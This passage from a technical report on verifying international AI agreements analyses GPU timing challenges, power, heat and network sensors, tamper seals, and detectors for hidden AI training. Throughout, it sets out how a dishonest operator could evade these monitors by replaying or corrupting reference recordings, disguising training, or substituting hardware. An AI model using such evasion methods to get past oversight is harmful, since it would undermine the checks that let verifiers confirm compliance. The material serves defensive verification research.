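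The result depends on a complete recording of the permitted work, but not on a challenge. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time. He also warns that a corrupt recording can undermine the check. A verifier could reduce this risk by requesting the reference jobs itself at random times, so the operator could not prepare special versions of them.

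### Challenges that a GPU must answer

A verifier can also send a GPU a problem and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues designed four such tests in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), for cases where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU. If the GPU is busy with other work, it should take longer to answer. The verifier checks the answer and measures the delay with its own clock, so altered readings on the server cannot change either result.

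| Test | What the GPU has to do | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Other work that uses the processor and memory |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two very large tables of numbers | Other work on the circuits that AI models mostly use |
| Delay function | Perform a long series of steps that it cannot skip or run side by side | Other work on the general-purpose circuits |
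| Memory residency | Hash a large block of random data stored in its memory | Moving the block out to make room for something else |

The search in the proof-of-work test involves luck, so a single slow answer is weak evidence. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so averaging 100 answers still leaves an uncertainty of about 10%. Times for the delay function vary much less.

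The matrix test is closer to real AI work. On an H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU, the team multiplied tables with 32,768 rows and columns. To check the product, the verifier multiplies both sides of the equation by a list of random numbers and compares the results. It repeats this five times. A wrong product passes each round with a probability of at most one half, so the probability that it passes all five is at most 1 in 32. By a simple count of operations, the check takes roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

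Monfared and colleagues found that GPUs answered the proof-of-work, delay and matrix tests more slowly when they were also running a language model. In the proof-of-work test, a model that used about 9 gigabytes of memory slowed the answers more than one that used 2.

The memory test uses less power because it does not run continuously. The verifier places a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the GPU's fast memory, then sends challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes. Each challenge contains a new random number that the GPU must combine with the data. If the operator has moved the block to the server's ordinary memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 tests on an H100, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds. When the team ran a model too large to fit beside the block, part of the block spilled into ordinary memory and the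 delay was visible.

The operator cannot predict when a challenge will come, so it has to keep the block in memory rather than run a large hidden model for most of the day and restore the block just before a test. But an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and the block takes up only 60, so a smaller hidden job could run in the remaining 20. An honest operator would also lose the use of those 60 gigabytes, so the test seems best suited to GPUs that the operator has declared idle.

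Kimpson and colleagues object that challenge-response tests like these run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. The objection is strongest when the verifier needs to know which machine responded. Monfared and colleagues identify the GPU model that produced a response from small rounding errors that differ between models. Their method cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so an undeclared H100 in another room could respond in place of a declared one.

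Monfared and colleagues accept this possibility because they aim to rule out answers from other kinds of hardware. If each declared GPU had its own block of random data, the operator would need about one spare H100 for each GPU it wanted to free. It might as well run the hidden work on the spares, since the verifier never challenges GPUs it doesn't know about.

The objection is weaker for the answers themselves. The operator cannot reliably fake a correct matrix product without doing the calculation, and altered software cannot slow the verifier's clock. But the operator can blame a late answer on the network or a fault. A correct answer that arrives on time also shows only that some machine did the requested work, and is little evidence of what other machines were doing.

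Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use and do not claim to prove that a GPU ran a particular program. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest operator. They tested individual GPUs, so the results do not show how the method would work across thousands of chips whose operator was trying to defeat it.

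### Grid frequency as a timestamp

Power recordings can also contain an unintentional timestamp. Alternating current on a public grid runs at about 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country. The exact frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, and it is nearly the same across one connected grid. Forensic analysts have used these changes to date audio recordings that picked up electrical hum.

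A verifier could record the frequency from a wall socket elsewhere on the same grid and compare it with the frequency in a site's power recording. An old recording would contain the wrong pattern. Suppose the frequency typically varies by 0.02 hertz and the verifier requires ten values, taken far enough apart to be unrelated, to match within 0.002 hertz. An unrelated recording would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching all ten. An attacker with a year of recordings to search, or about 525,600 possible starting minutes, would still have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding a match.

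A frequency check would be strong evidence against somebody who replayed an unaltered recording, but weak evidence against an operator that expected the check. The operator can read the frequency from its own supply at that moment, stretch or compress an old waveform to match it, and scale the electrical current to show any amount of power. Nobody can predict the frequency, but the operator learns it at the same time as the verifier.

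Many readings do not contain the timestamp. A meter that stores only the average power for each minute discards the waveform. Readings taken behind the power shelves, where the servers and GPUs run on direct current, would show little or no trace of the grid's frequency. A site disconnected from the public grid and running on its own generators would have its own frequency, and the verifier would have no outside record to compare it with.

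The timestamp would be more useful on the verifier's own sealed meter. The verifier could use it to confirm that the meter's clock was right and that the meter had stayed connected to the local grid, but the meter would have to sample the waveform many times in each cycle.

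## Which signs of data-center activity lie outside the operator's control?

An operator can rewrite any number that passes through its own machines, so a verifier needs to measure power, heat and network traffic with instruments the verifier controls. Instruments closer to the chip give more detail but require more access. Satellites can observe a site without permission, but their images cannot reliably distinguish a small data center from a hospital.

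### Current, heat and sound

A chip's power cable is about as close as a verifier can get without altering the server. Kimpson clamped a coil around a GPU's power cable and recorded 199,808 samples a second, enough to follow changes of up to about 100,000 cycles a second. At two bytes a sample, one GPU would produce about 35 gigabytes of data a day and a 72-GPU rack about 2.5 terabytes, so a verifier would have to process most of the data on site.

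The coil gives no signal when the current is perfectly steady, and Kimpson did not measure the voltage. His set-up can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but not how much energy it used. It also covered only one cable, so it would have missed any power the card drew through its slot on the server's board.

Kimpson assumes that the verifier owns the probe and that the operator cannot touch it. But the verifier makes the reference recordings on the operator's own chips, so the operator can corrupt them by secretly running training at the time. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour. The detector then missed one form of hidden training completely, although nobody had touched the sensor or its data.

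Putting a sensor on every chip would take millions of devices and, according to Baker and colleagues, some servers would need redesigned hardware to fit a sensor between the chip and its power supply. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, but it would also measure the power used by switches, network cards and other parts, which was more than half the total in the idle NVIDIA rack described earlier. For a whole site, a few standard electricity meters might be enough.

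A site-wide meter could still pick up signs of training if it recorded quickly enough. In each training step, the chips use a lot of power to compute, then less to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) puts the rate of this cycle at about once a second and models how it would appear to a meter outside the chips. A meter needs more than two readings a second to follow the cycle, so an ordinary billing meter that stores one total every quarter of an hour would miss it. An operator could also blur the cycle by changing the timing of its steps or running other work in the gaps.

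A verifier can measure heat without opening the coolant loop by clamping an ultrasonic flow meter to a pipe and attaching temperature sensors to the pipes going in and out. Because water takes time to circulate, the result describes heat output over minutes, not from moment to moment. It also depends heavily on the temperature sensors. In the earlier rack example, the coolant warmed by 4.75 degrees, so if one sensor read 0.1 degrees too high and the other 0.1 too low, the calculated heat would be wrong by about 4%, or 1 kW out of 23.5. The operator could also send some heat through a second loop or into the air, so an inspector has to trace the pipes as well as read the sensors.

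Kimpson and colleagues also list an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera as off-chip sensors that could sit beside a rack. An antenna might fill one gap left by power meters, since Baker and colleagues suggest using electromagnetic measurements to check a chip's clock speed. A microphone would mostly record fans and pumps, whose speed the operator can change without changing the computation. Sound might give an inspector a reason to ask questions, as rotor noise could have at Natanz, but it is a poor measure of how much computing took place.

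### Taps on the network cables

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues think installing them would be very difficult. Those links carry terabytes a second, their designs are proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory with the chip. Links between servers or racks carry around 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open standards, but a tap between racks would miss any job that fits inside one 72-GPU rack.

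A tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only a sample. If it kept one byte in 100,000, it would store about 86 gigabytes a day and fill the drive in nearly 12 days. The verifier would then have to work out whether the sampled data could have come from the declared job alone, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. If the link is encrypted, the tap collects only scrambled data unless the operator discloses the key.

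*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the links between a data center and the outside world. The device would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the two sides could rerun the work without revealing it.

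If the operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random picks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 0.1% of the records misreported, 3,200 picks would find at least one about 96% of the time, however much traffic the site handles.

The device also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes do not cover, such as packet timing or spare header fields. It evens out the timing and overwrites the spare fields with random values that the two sides generate together.

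Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber and contain no software, let the operator copy every hash on its way to the verifier and check that nothing else is leaving. Cankaya and colleagues chose this arrangement because a survey of ways to check chips for hidden flaws found no single technique good enough against a highly capable opponent.

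The design by Cankaya and colleagues makes it harder to get the results of covert compute out of the building, but does not detect the compute directly. It relies on separate physical monitoring to rule out a second cable or a hidden radio. Even the site's own monitoring data could carry a hidden message, because the verifier cannot recompute a GPU's temperature or a fan's speed to check it. They would therefore limit how much of that data may leave. The device is still a design, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

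### The utility's meter and the view from above

The electricity company's meter already measures what a site takes from the grid, and the operator does not own the meter or handle its data. Data centers stand out in the company's records because they use a lot of power almost constantly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. But other sites have similarly flat loads, including 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A 0.1 MW site would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

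The utility is also less independent under an international agreement than in a domestic case. Baker and colleagues consider scenarios in which a government coordinates chip designers, cloud companies and users against the verifier. That government could probably direct the electricity company too, so the operator's allies might control the meter even though the operator would not.

Satellites do not depend on anyone at the site. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' reports of their nuclear activities and plan inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. They suggest that states could also promise not to interfere with each other's observation, as the United States and Russia did in the START nuclear arms treaties.

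A data center's most useful visible feature is its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of sites that nobody is trying to hide. It measures size by the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Can a satellite image identify it? |
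|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | No |

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one program that recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that operators could deliberately hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

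Satellite images of a known site can show a new building or extra cooling, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. The table below lists who would hold each kind of evidence and what the operator could still influence.

| Sign | Who would own the sensor and its data | What the operator can still shape |
|---|---|---|
| Current on a chip's supply cable | Verifier | Timing and type of work, and what runs during reference recordings |
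| Power into a rack or site | Verifier | Extra load, or power arriving by another cable |
| Heat in the coolant | Verifier | Route by which heat leaves |
| Electromagnetic signals and sound | Verifier | Other equipment nearby, fan speeds |
| Traffic between racks | Verifier, after both sides inspect the tap | How it divides the work, and whether it encrypts the traffic |
| Traffic in and out of the building | Both sides | Content that nobody can recompute |
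| Electricity from the grid | Utility | Its own generation |
| Cooling equipment and heat seen from above | Verifier's government or a satellite company | Site size, location and concealment |

### The proposals

Baker and colleagues organize their six layers by where the evidence comes from. The first relies on security features inside the AI chips, which could sign records of the chips' work. Network taps and analog sensors outside the chips are two more. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, while the layers based on people could start sooner.

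*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts more weight on inspectors' access. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, while most of the technical mechanisms would take years to develop. One mechanism they favor would limit network traffic instead of just measuring it. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the building. The slow link could carry a chatbot's replies but not the much larger exchanges needed to train a model across many groups. The operator could turn off a software limit, so the limit would need to be physical and someone would need to watch the cables.

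Researchers also describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip inside a protective enclosure. It could save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it can communicate with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that one processor in one enclosure is easier to protect than many small metering circuits spread across a chip, but it is also a single point of failure. Someone who compromised the processor could falsify the records of the chip's work, memory and traffic together.

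Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include measuring devices outside the chips. They divide the problem into keeping known chips compliant, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think that cameras, outside measurements, on-chip checks and repeated calculations could together deal with the known chips if states implemented them successfully, and that the authorities could cut the power if doubts remained. Instruments in declared buildings provide no evidence about undeclared ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the harder problem as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

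### What the layers still share

Baker and colleagues' layers gather evidence in "largely independent" ways, since a tap and a power meter measure different things. But the layers could end up depending on the same equipment or people.

| Layer | What it could share with another layer |
|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip's maker, if the verifier tests other evidence on the same kind of chip |
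| Network taps | Enclosures, cameras, clock, data link and analysis cluster |
| Analog sensors | The same enclosures, cameras, clock, data link and analysis cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | The same employees as the interviews |
| Interviews | The same employees as the whistleblower programs |
| National intelligence | Informants among those employees, though intercepted communications are separate |

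The analysis cluster is the most serious overlap. To learn how much energy the declared work should have used, the verifier would rerun parts of it on a secure group of computers that Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The verifier would also need similar computers to analyze data from the network taps. If power and network monitoring used the same cluster, anyone who compromised it could make both sets of data appear to match the declaration without tampering with a sensor.

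The verifier may want to rerun the work on the same kind of chip that the operator uses, but a flaw that the chip's maker hid in every copy could then cause the same failure in both clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the program to run on different hardware and comparing the results. The copies of fast16 show why rerunning the work on a second computer of the same type would not be enough.

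Even simple parts such as a clock or a data link can matter. If the operator's time server dates all the records, the operator could change its time so that an hour of high power use appears to fall in an hour of declared heavy work. A data link is less dangerous if every instrument signs its own records, since whoever controls the link could then block or delay the data but not alter it.

The interviews and the whistleblower program might both produce nothing if a violator gave the secret work to a small, loyal group and closely watched everyone involved. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

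### Keeping an instrument honest

An instrument in a data center spends most of its time in a building that the operator controls. A tamper-evident seal leaves a visible trace if someone opens the instrument, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. A tamper-proof housing is meant to keep intruders out or to destroy something valuable, such as the signing key, before they reach it. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proofing much harder to achieve than tamper evidence. Seals work only if someone checks them, so the verifier has to inspect at least a random sample. Cameras can record visits between inspections, but they need seals too.

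The seal has to cover both the instrument and the point where it meets the cable. Otherwise, an operator could move the sensor to another cable and every later part of the system would still work. The verifier must also look for cables and backup generators that bypass the meter. In a related IAEA practice called design information verification, inspectors check a facility against its drawings, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms or pipes.

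When data is signed at the sensor, the device that turns the electrical signal into numbers also signs them with a key that never leaves the sealed housing. The verifier still needs to check the sensor's calibration by measuring the same current with a portable meter.

Inspectors do not have to test every sensor on every visit. Suppose a site has 200 rack meters and the operator has altered 10 of them. An inspector who tests 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one altered meter. Three visits, each with a new random selection, raise the chance to about 96%. This assumes that the operator cannot restore the altered meters before the inspector reaches them, so the inspector should choose which meters to test at the last moment.

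The IAEA has long kept instruments in plants run by others. According to Baker and colleagues, its inspectors read the instruments' logs on site while the facility's owner supervises, and the owner may examine a random sample of the instruments for unauthorized functions. The agency's standard safeguards agreement also lets inspectors check the calibration of a plant's own instruments, bring their own equipment and apply seals.

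A verifier could use the same approach for a meter it shares with a data center's operator, such as one already installed on the main supply. It would test the meter against one of its own, seal it, and copy the signal before it enters the operator's equipment.

### The operator's reasons for refusing

Honest operators also have reasons to object to these instruments. Network taps handle model weights, customers' data and program code. A power sensor records much less, but a detailed power trace could still help a competitor work out how a company trains its models. Any instrument could hide a transmitter or a means of sabotage.

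Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs. The operator could oversee the devices' manufacture, scan each one on delivery, and take apart a few chosen at random. This would work well against a verifier that modified many devices but poorly against one that modified a single device. If the verifier delivers 12 devices and the operator dismantles two, the chance of finding one bugged device that the scans missed is one in six.

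Keeping the instruments off the internet would prevent them from sending stolen data home or receiving a command to sabotage many servers at once. But the verifier would then get most of its evidence only when inspectors visited. If they came every three months, as IAEA inspectors did at Natanz, a training run of that length could finish before anyone examined the records. A short daily message of fixed length would be a compromise, because it could not carry much stolen information.

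Operators and verifiers also disagree about how much to reveal. Publishing the verifier's tests would help the operator check that they are harmless, but it would also help a dishonest operator prepare for them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests and keeping others secret. An operator may find a neutral international body easier to accept as the verifier than a rival government, but such a body would take time to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

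### A layout with no common machine

Suppose a site declares 10 MW of AI work. It has one electricity supply, one hall with water-cooled racks, and two optical fibers to the outside world. The verifier installs three recorders. The first measures power on the main supply cable. The second measures the flow and temperature of the water entering and leaving the hall. The third uses splitters to record hashes of the traffic on both fibers, and samples of the traffic from racks the verifier chooses at random.

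The three recorders come from different makers and do not share firmware. Each has its own seal and clock. Each also creates its own signing key inside its housing, so no single computer holds all three keys. No cable connects the recorders to one another or to the operator's management network. Different teams install them, because one dishonest technician could otherwise compromise all three.

Ordinary clocks are good enough for comparing hourly figures. A typical quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million would be wrong by about two and a half minutes after three months. The inspectors can measure this drift at each visit and correct for it.

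Once a day, each recorder signs a 32-byte hash of that day's records, and the operator forwards the signed hash to the verifier. Nobody can then change the records unnoticed. On each visit, inspectors copy the full records while the operator's staff watch, and both sides keep a copy. Two computers of different makes, in separate laboratories, then check the signatures and compare power, heat and traffic with the declared work.

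| Compromised machine | What it could alter | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's BMCs or central database | The operator's own figures | All three recorders |
| Power recorder | Power | Heat recorder, portable meter |
| Heat recorder | Heat | Power recorder |
| Traffic recorder | Traffic | Power and heat that the declared work cannot explain |
| One laboratory's computer | Its own results | The other laboratory, using the same signed records |
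| Camera | Footage of the cabinets | Broken seals |
| Computer that forwards the daily hashes | Nothing, though it could block them | Missing hashes |

If someone altered the power recorder at a data center drawing 10 MW to hide 1 MW, it would show 9 MW while the heat recorder still showed about 10. Inspectors would notice the difference even if the heat measurement were off by 5%, or 0.5 MW. They could mistake a gap of 0.3 MW for an ordinary error in the heat measurement. A portable meter accurate to 1% would measure the main supply to within 0.1 MW and reveal the missing 0.3 MW, but only if the recorder was giving false readings during the test. Inspectors should therefore sometimes leave the meter in place for several weeks, in a sealed box, without telling the operator which days they will compare.

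## How much hidden computing can a trusted power meter rule out?

Even a tamper-proof power meter leaves room for covert computing, because the same amount of energy can be used for very different amounts of arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, a verifier with a perfect power reading from an NVIDIA A100 GPU could not rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the maximum the GPU could have done in the declared number format. Researchers report recognizing AI training from a GPU's power or current with accuracies of 97% or more, but those figures measure how well they can identify the type of computing, not its amount.

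### Two limits on hidden work

A GPU's power draw at any moment is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

Overhead is the power the chip draws beyond what its arithmetic uses, such as power lost to leakage current or drawn by idle circuits. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter reads power exactly. They also assume that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to confirm by another method. The operator controls everything else, including the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the clock speed, all of which change the energy per operation. The meter shows none of these choices, and the operator can use them to shape the power signal while every reading stays accurate.

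Over a longer period, the verifier learns the total energy E:

E = d × D + u × H + V,

where D is the number of declared operations, H the number of hidden ones, d and u the energy that each kind costs, and V the overhead. The verifier knows E and D. For d and V it knows only a range.

Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier should raise an alarm only if E is higher than an honest site could explain:

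E > dₘₐₓ × D + Vₘₐₓ.

A dishonest operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, at dₘᵢₙ, keeps the overhead at Vₘᵢₙ, and spends the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is then

H = [(dₘₐₓ − dₘᵢₙ) × D + (Vₘₐₓ − Vₘᵢₙ)] ÷ u.

This is the energy limit. It rises with D, because more declared work gives the operator more cover.

The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. Let C be the number of operations the chip could do over the whole period in the declared format. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, the rest of the time is free, and the hidden work may run in a faster format. The capacity limit is

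H = (1 − h) × γ × C,

where γ is the speed of the hidden format divided by the speed of the declared one. The operator can hide no more than the smaller of the two limits.

In an example from Kimpson and colleagues, the declared work fills half of the period and uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16). An A100 can do at most 312 trillion fp16 operations a second, or 624 trillion operations on 8-bit integers (int8). Hidden int8 work can therefore do as many operations in the free half as fp16 work could do in the whole period.

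Their measurements show that the energy limit would allow this. An fp16 operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a hidden int8 operation uses as little as 0.51, and the overhead can vary by 41.2 watts. Suppose the period lasts ten seconds and the declared work, 1.56 quadrillion operations, takes five of them. Doing that work at 1.10 picojoules per operation instead of 2.19 saves about 1,700 joules, and low overhead saves another 412. The total is enough energy for about 4.1 quadrillion hidden operations, more than the 3.12 quadrillion that fit into the remaining five seconds.

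The table repeats this calculation for other amounts of declared work. All the limits are multiples of C.

| Share of capacity the declared work uses | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Most the operator could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

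The worst case is at 42%, where the two limits meet. A verifier has to plan for it because the operator chooses how much work to declare.

An agreement could require operators to keep their declared chips busy, leaving less time for hidden work. But real programs seldom reach a chip's advertised speed. The fp16 test program that Kimpson and colleagues used reached 247 trillion operations a second, or 79% of the peak. An honest operator running that program nonstop would still seem to have about a fifth of its capacity free, in theory enough for hidden int8 work of about 0.42.

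### What the A100 measurements show

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound. It assumes that the operator combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, which may be impossible in a single program. The lowest-energy hidden operations in the experiment also multiplied zeros, which is useless.

To find out how much computing an operator could hide, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of ten-second tests on an A100. In the honest test, the GPU did the declared work on values that take a lot of energy to multiply, then sat idle. In the dishonest test, it did the same number of declared operations on values that take less energy to multiply and used the saved energy for hidden int8 work. They counted the dishonest test as undetected if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations. The most they could hide was 0.41, with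 the declared work using about 22% of the capacity. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.72 at that point. The worst case for this GPU therefore lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

A verifier can lower the upper bound on hidden computing by learning more than the power reading. Each row of the table also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Most the operator could hide |
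|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from rerunning it at the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The GPU was never cold and idle during the period | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work narrows the range of d almost to a single value, but this helps only if the verifier also knows the operator's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues write that no available method can establish that speed, and that without it the ceiling stays at about 1. They also assume that the energy per operation of the verifier's hardware is within 0.05 picojoules of the operator's. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent chips from different makers, the ceiling would be about 0.54.

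The largest later reduction assumes that the operator wants to run something similar to a trained language model on real text. Kimpson and colleagues ran part of such a model on real text and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. If the hidden work uses that much, the saved energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations. The measurements don't prevent the operator from running other kinds of work, so the figure of 0.059 depends on this assumption.

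For scale, US Executive Order 14110 temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a site had 10,000 A100s and the results for one GPU applied to all of them, which Kimpson and colleagues have not shown, it could hide 10²⁶ operations in about 320 days at 1.16, or in about 17 years at 0.059.

The energy measurements came from the GPU's built-in counter, which was trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter outside the server would also record power supply losses and the draw of the fans, which would widen the range of the overhead and let the operator hide more computing.

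### Recognizing training from its power use

The energy calculation leaves out how power rises and falls over time, which can reveal what type of work a chip is doing. In both training and inference, the GPU runs data forward through the model, but in training it then works backward to find how each of the model's weights should change, and updates them. The speed of the update depends mostly on the speed of the memory, so the GPU draws noticeably less power for a moment.

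In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 openly available language models, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common type would have been right 55% of the time.

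A much slower instrument would have worked nearly as well. The coil's signal was digitized about 10 million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95% using only one sample in 256.

The researchers next tried to disguise the training. They made 680 more recordings using four strategies, which changed the timing of the training or mixed it with inference. For each strategy, they tested a detector that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three strategies. For the fourth, which mixed inference with a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in current during an update raised this to at least 98%. The rule caused no false alarms on the original recordings, but the researchers had tuned it on those recordings to avoid them.

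The disguise strategies also slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPUs' own readings instead of an outside sensor. They collected nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

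They then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the detector on them, which produced 20 families of evasion strategy. In the last round, the evader knew how the detector worked. The retrained detector caught 43% to 87% of the training hidden by such a strategy when it had not been trained on that strategy, and all of it once it had been trained on examples. It caught at least 99.6% of the training spread over several GPUs, which is closer to how companies train large models.

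Because the host controls these readings, an operator could send the verifier a recording of permitted work and defeat the detector without disguising its actual work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say the system would need readings that the operator cannot alter, signatures that prevent replay, and protection for the monitoring software itself. They also compared the reported power with readings from a plug-in meter for 49 workloads on one desktop computer. That comparison can reveal a faulty sensor, but it can't show what an operator might do on its own machines.

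The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. If a verifier checked a GPU every 30 seconds and the errors were spread evenly, it would get about 88 false alarms a day from that GPU. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these, but the detector would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, and that an operator cannot avoid this physical constraint without giving up the training. This is a good reason to expect that operators must give something up to disguise training. But total energy may still not expose it, because an operator can process less text or choose work that uses less energy per operation. The A100 tests show how much room this leaves for hidden training.

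### Checking against recordings of permitted work

A detector that has learned what training looks like may miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. Kimpson's detector instead learned only from recordings of declared work on the GPU it monitored. He calls this a signature check, and an operator has to imitate the declared work closely to pass it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives some support for recording on the operator's chips. It says that classifying a chip's work from its power use is difficult against a well-resourced state, but may be feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because they could then collect correctly labeled examples from the machines they will be monitoring.

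Kimpson used one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings of a small language model. The software learned what idling and the two stages of inference look like from one set of recordings, then scored each later five-second window by how much it differed from them. He set the threshold at the score that only 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of idling and inference. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

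Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and he counted those as detected. All 188 used the same class of evasion, in which training and inference took turns on the GPU.

There was only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. The inference recordings contained no false alarms, but they lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could be as high as about six an hour.

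An alarm from a signature check means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor signalled an alarm almost constantly during non-AI work, which it had no recordings of. He compares such alarms to the anomalies that nuclear inspectors find, which lead to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The check's accuracy also depends on when the verifier makes the reference recordings. When Kimpson used recordings from a single day in a smaller test, the check wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. Recording over several days reduced these false alarms.

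Classifiers also mislabel unfamiliar permitted work. Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to rebuild the detector they had trained to resist evasion, then tested it on his own recordings. It caught all the training that shared the GPU with inference, but it also labeled as training every window of the declared inference stage in which the model reads the user's prompt. A version trained without examples of evasion wrongly flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the hidden training runs completely.

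### Silent failures and how to find them

An operator that trains during the reference recordings can corrupt them. Kimpson damaged the reference in several ways and found that the monitor failed either loudly or silently. Leaving idling out of both parts of the reference caused a loud failure, with constant alarms that would alert a verifier to the mistake. In a silent failure, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work.

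The easiest way to corrupt the reference was to add training to the recordings that set the threshold. The 18 windows of training that Kimpson added to the 340 of declared work made up just over 5% of the total:

18 ÷ (340 + 18) = 5.03%.

The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed. Training windows have high scores, so once they made up 5% of the set, the threshold rose to the level of their scores. The monitor then missed every window of a run in which training shared the GPU with inference.

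The damage depends on the share of training in the recordings, so a stricter setting gives little protection. When Kimpson set the threshold at the score that only 1% of windows exceeded, four added windows were enough, and at 10% it took 38.

A verifier can test for silent failures with a positive control, by running known training work and checking that the monitor raises an alarm, but this does not always work. The table shows Kimpson's test results, and the last column follows from his detection rates.

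| What was wrong with the reference | What the monitor missed | Would a positive control expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idling helped to set the threshold, but the software had not learned what it looks like | All 188 hidden episodes | Yes. The monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, compared with 100% when the reference was complete |
| 18 windows of training among the recordings that set the threshold | One hidden run that shared the GPU with inference | Not with ordinary training, of which the monitor still flagged more than 99% |
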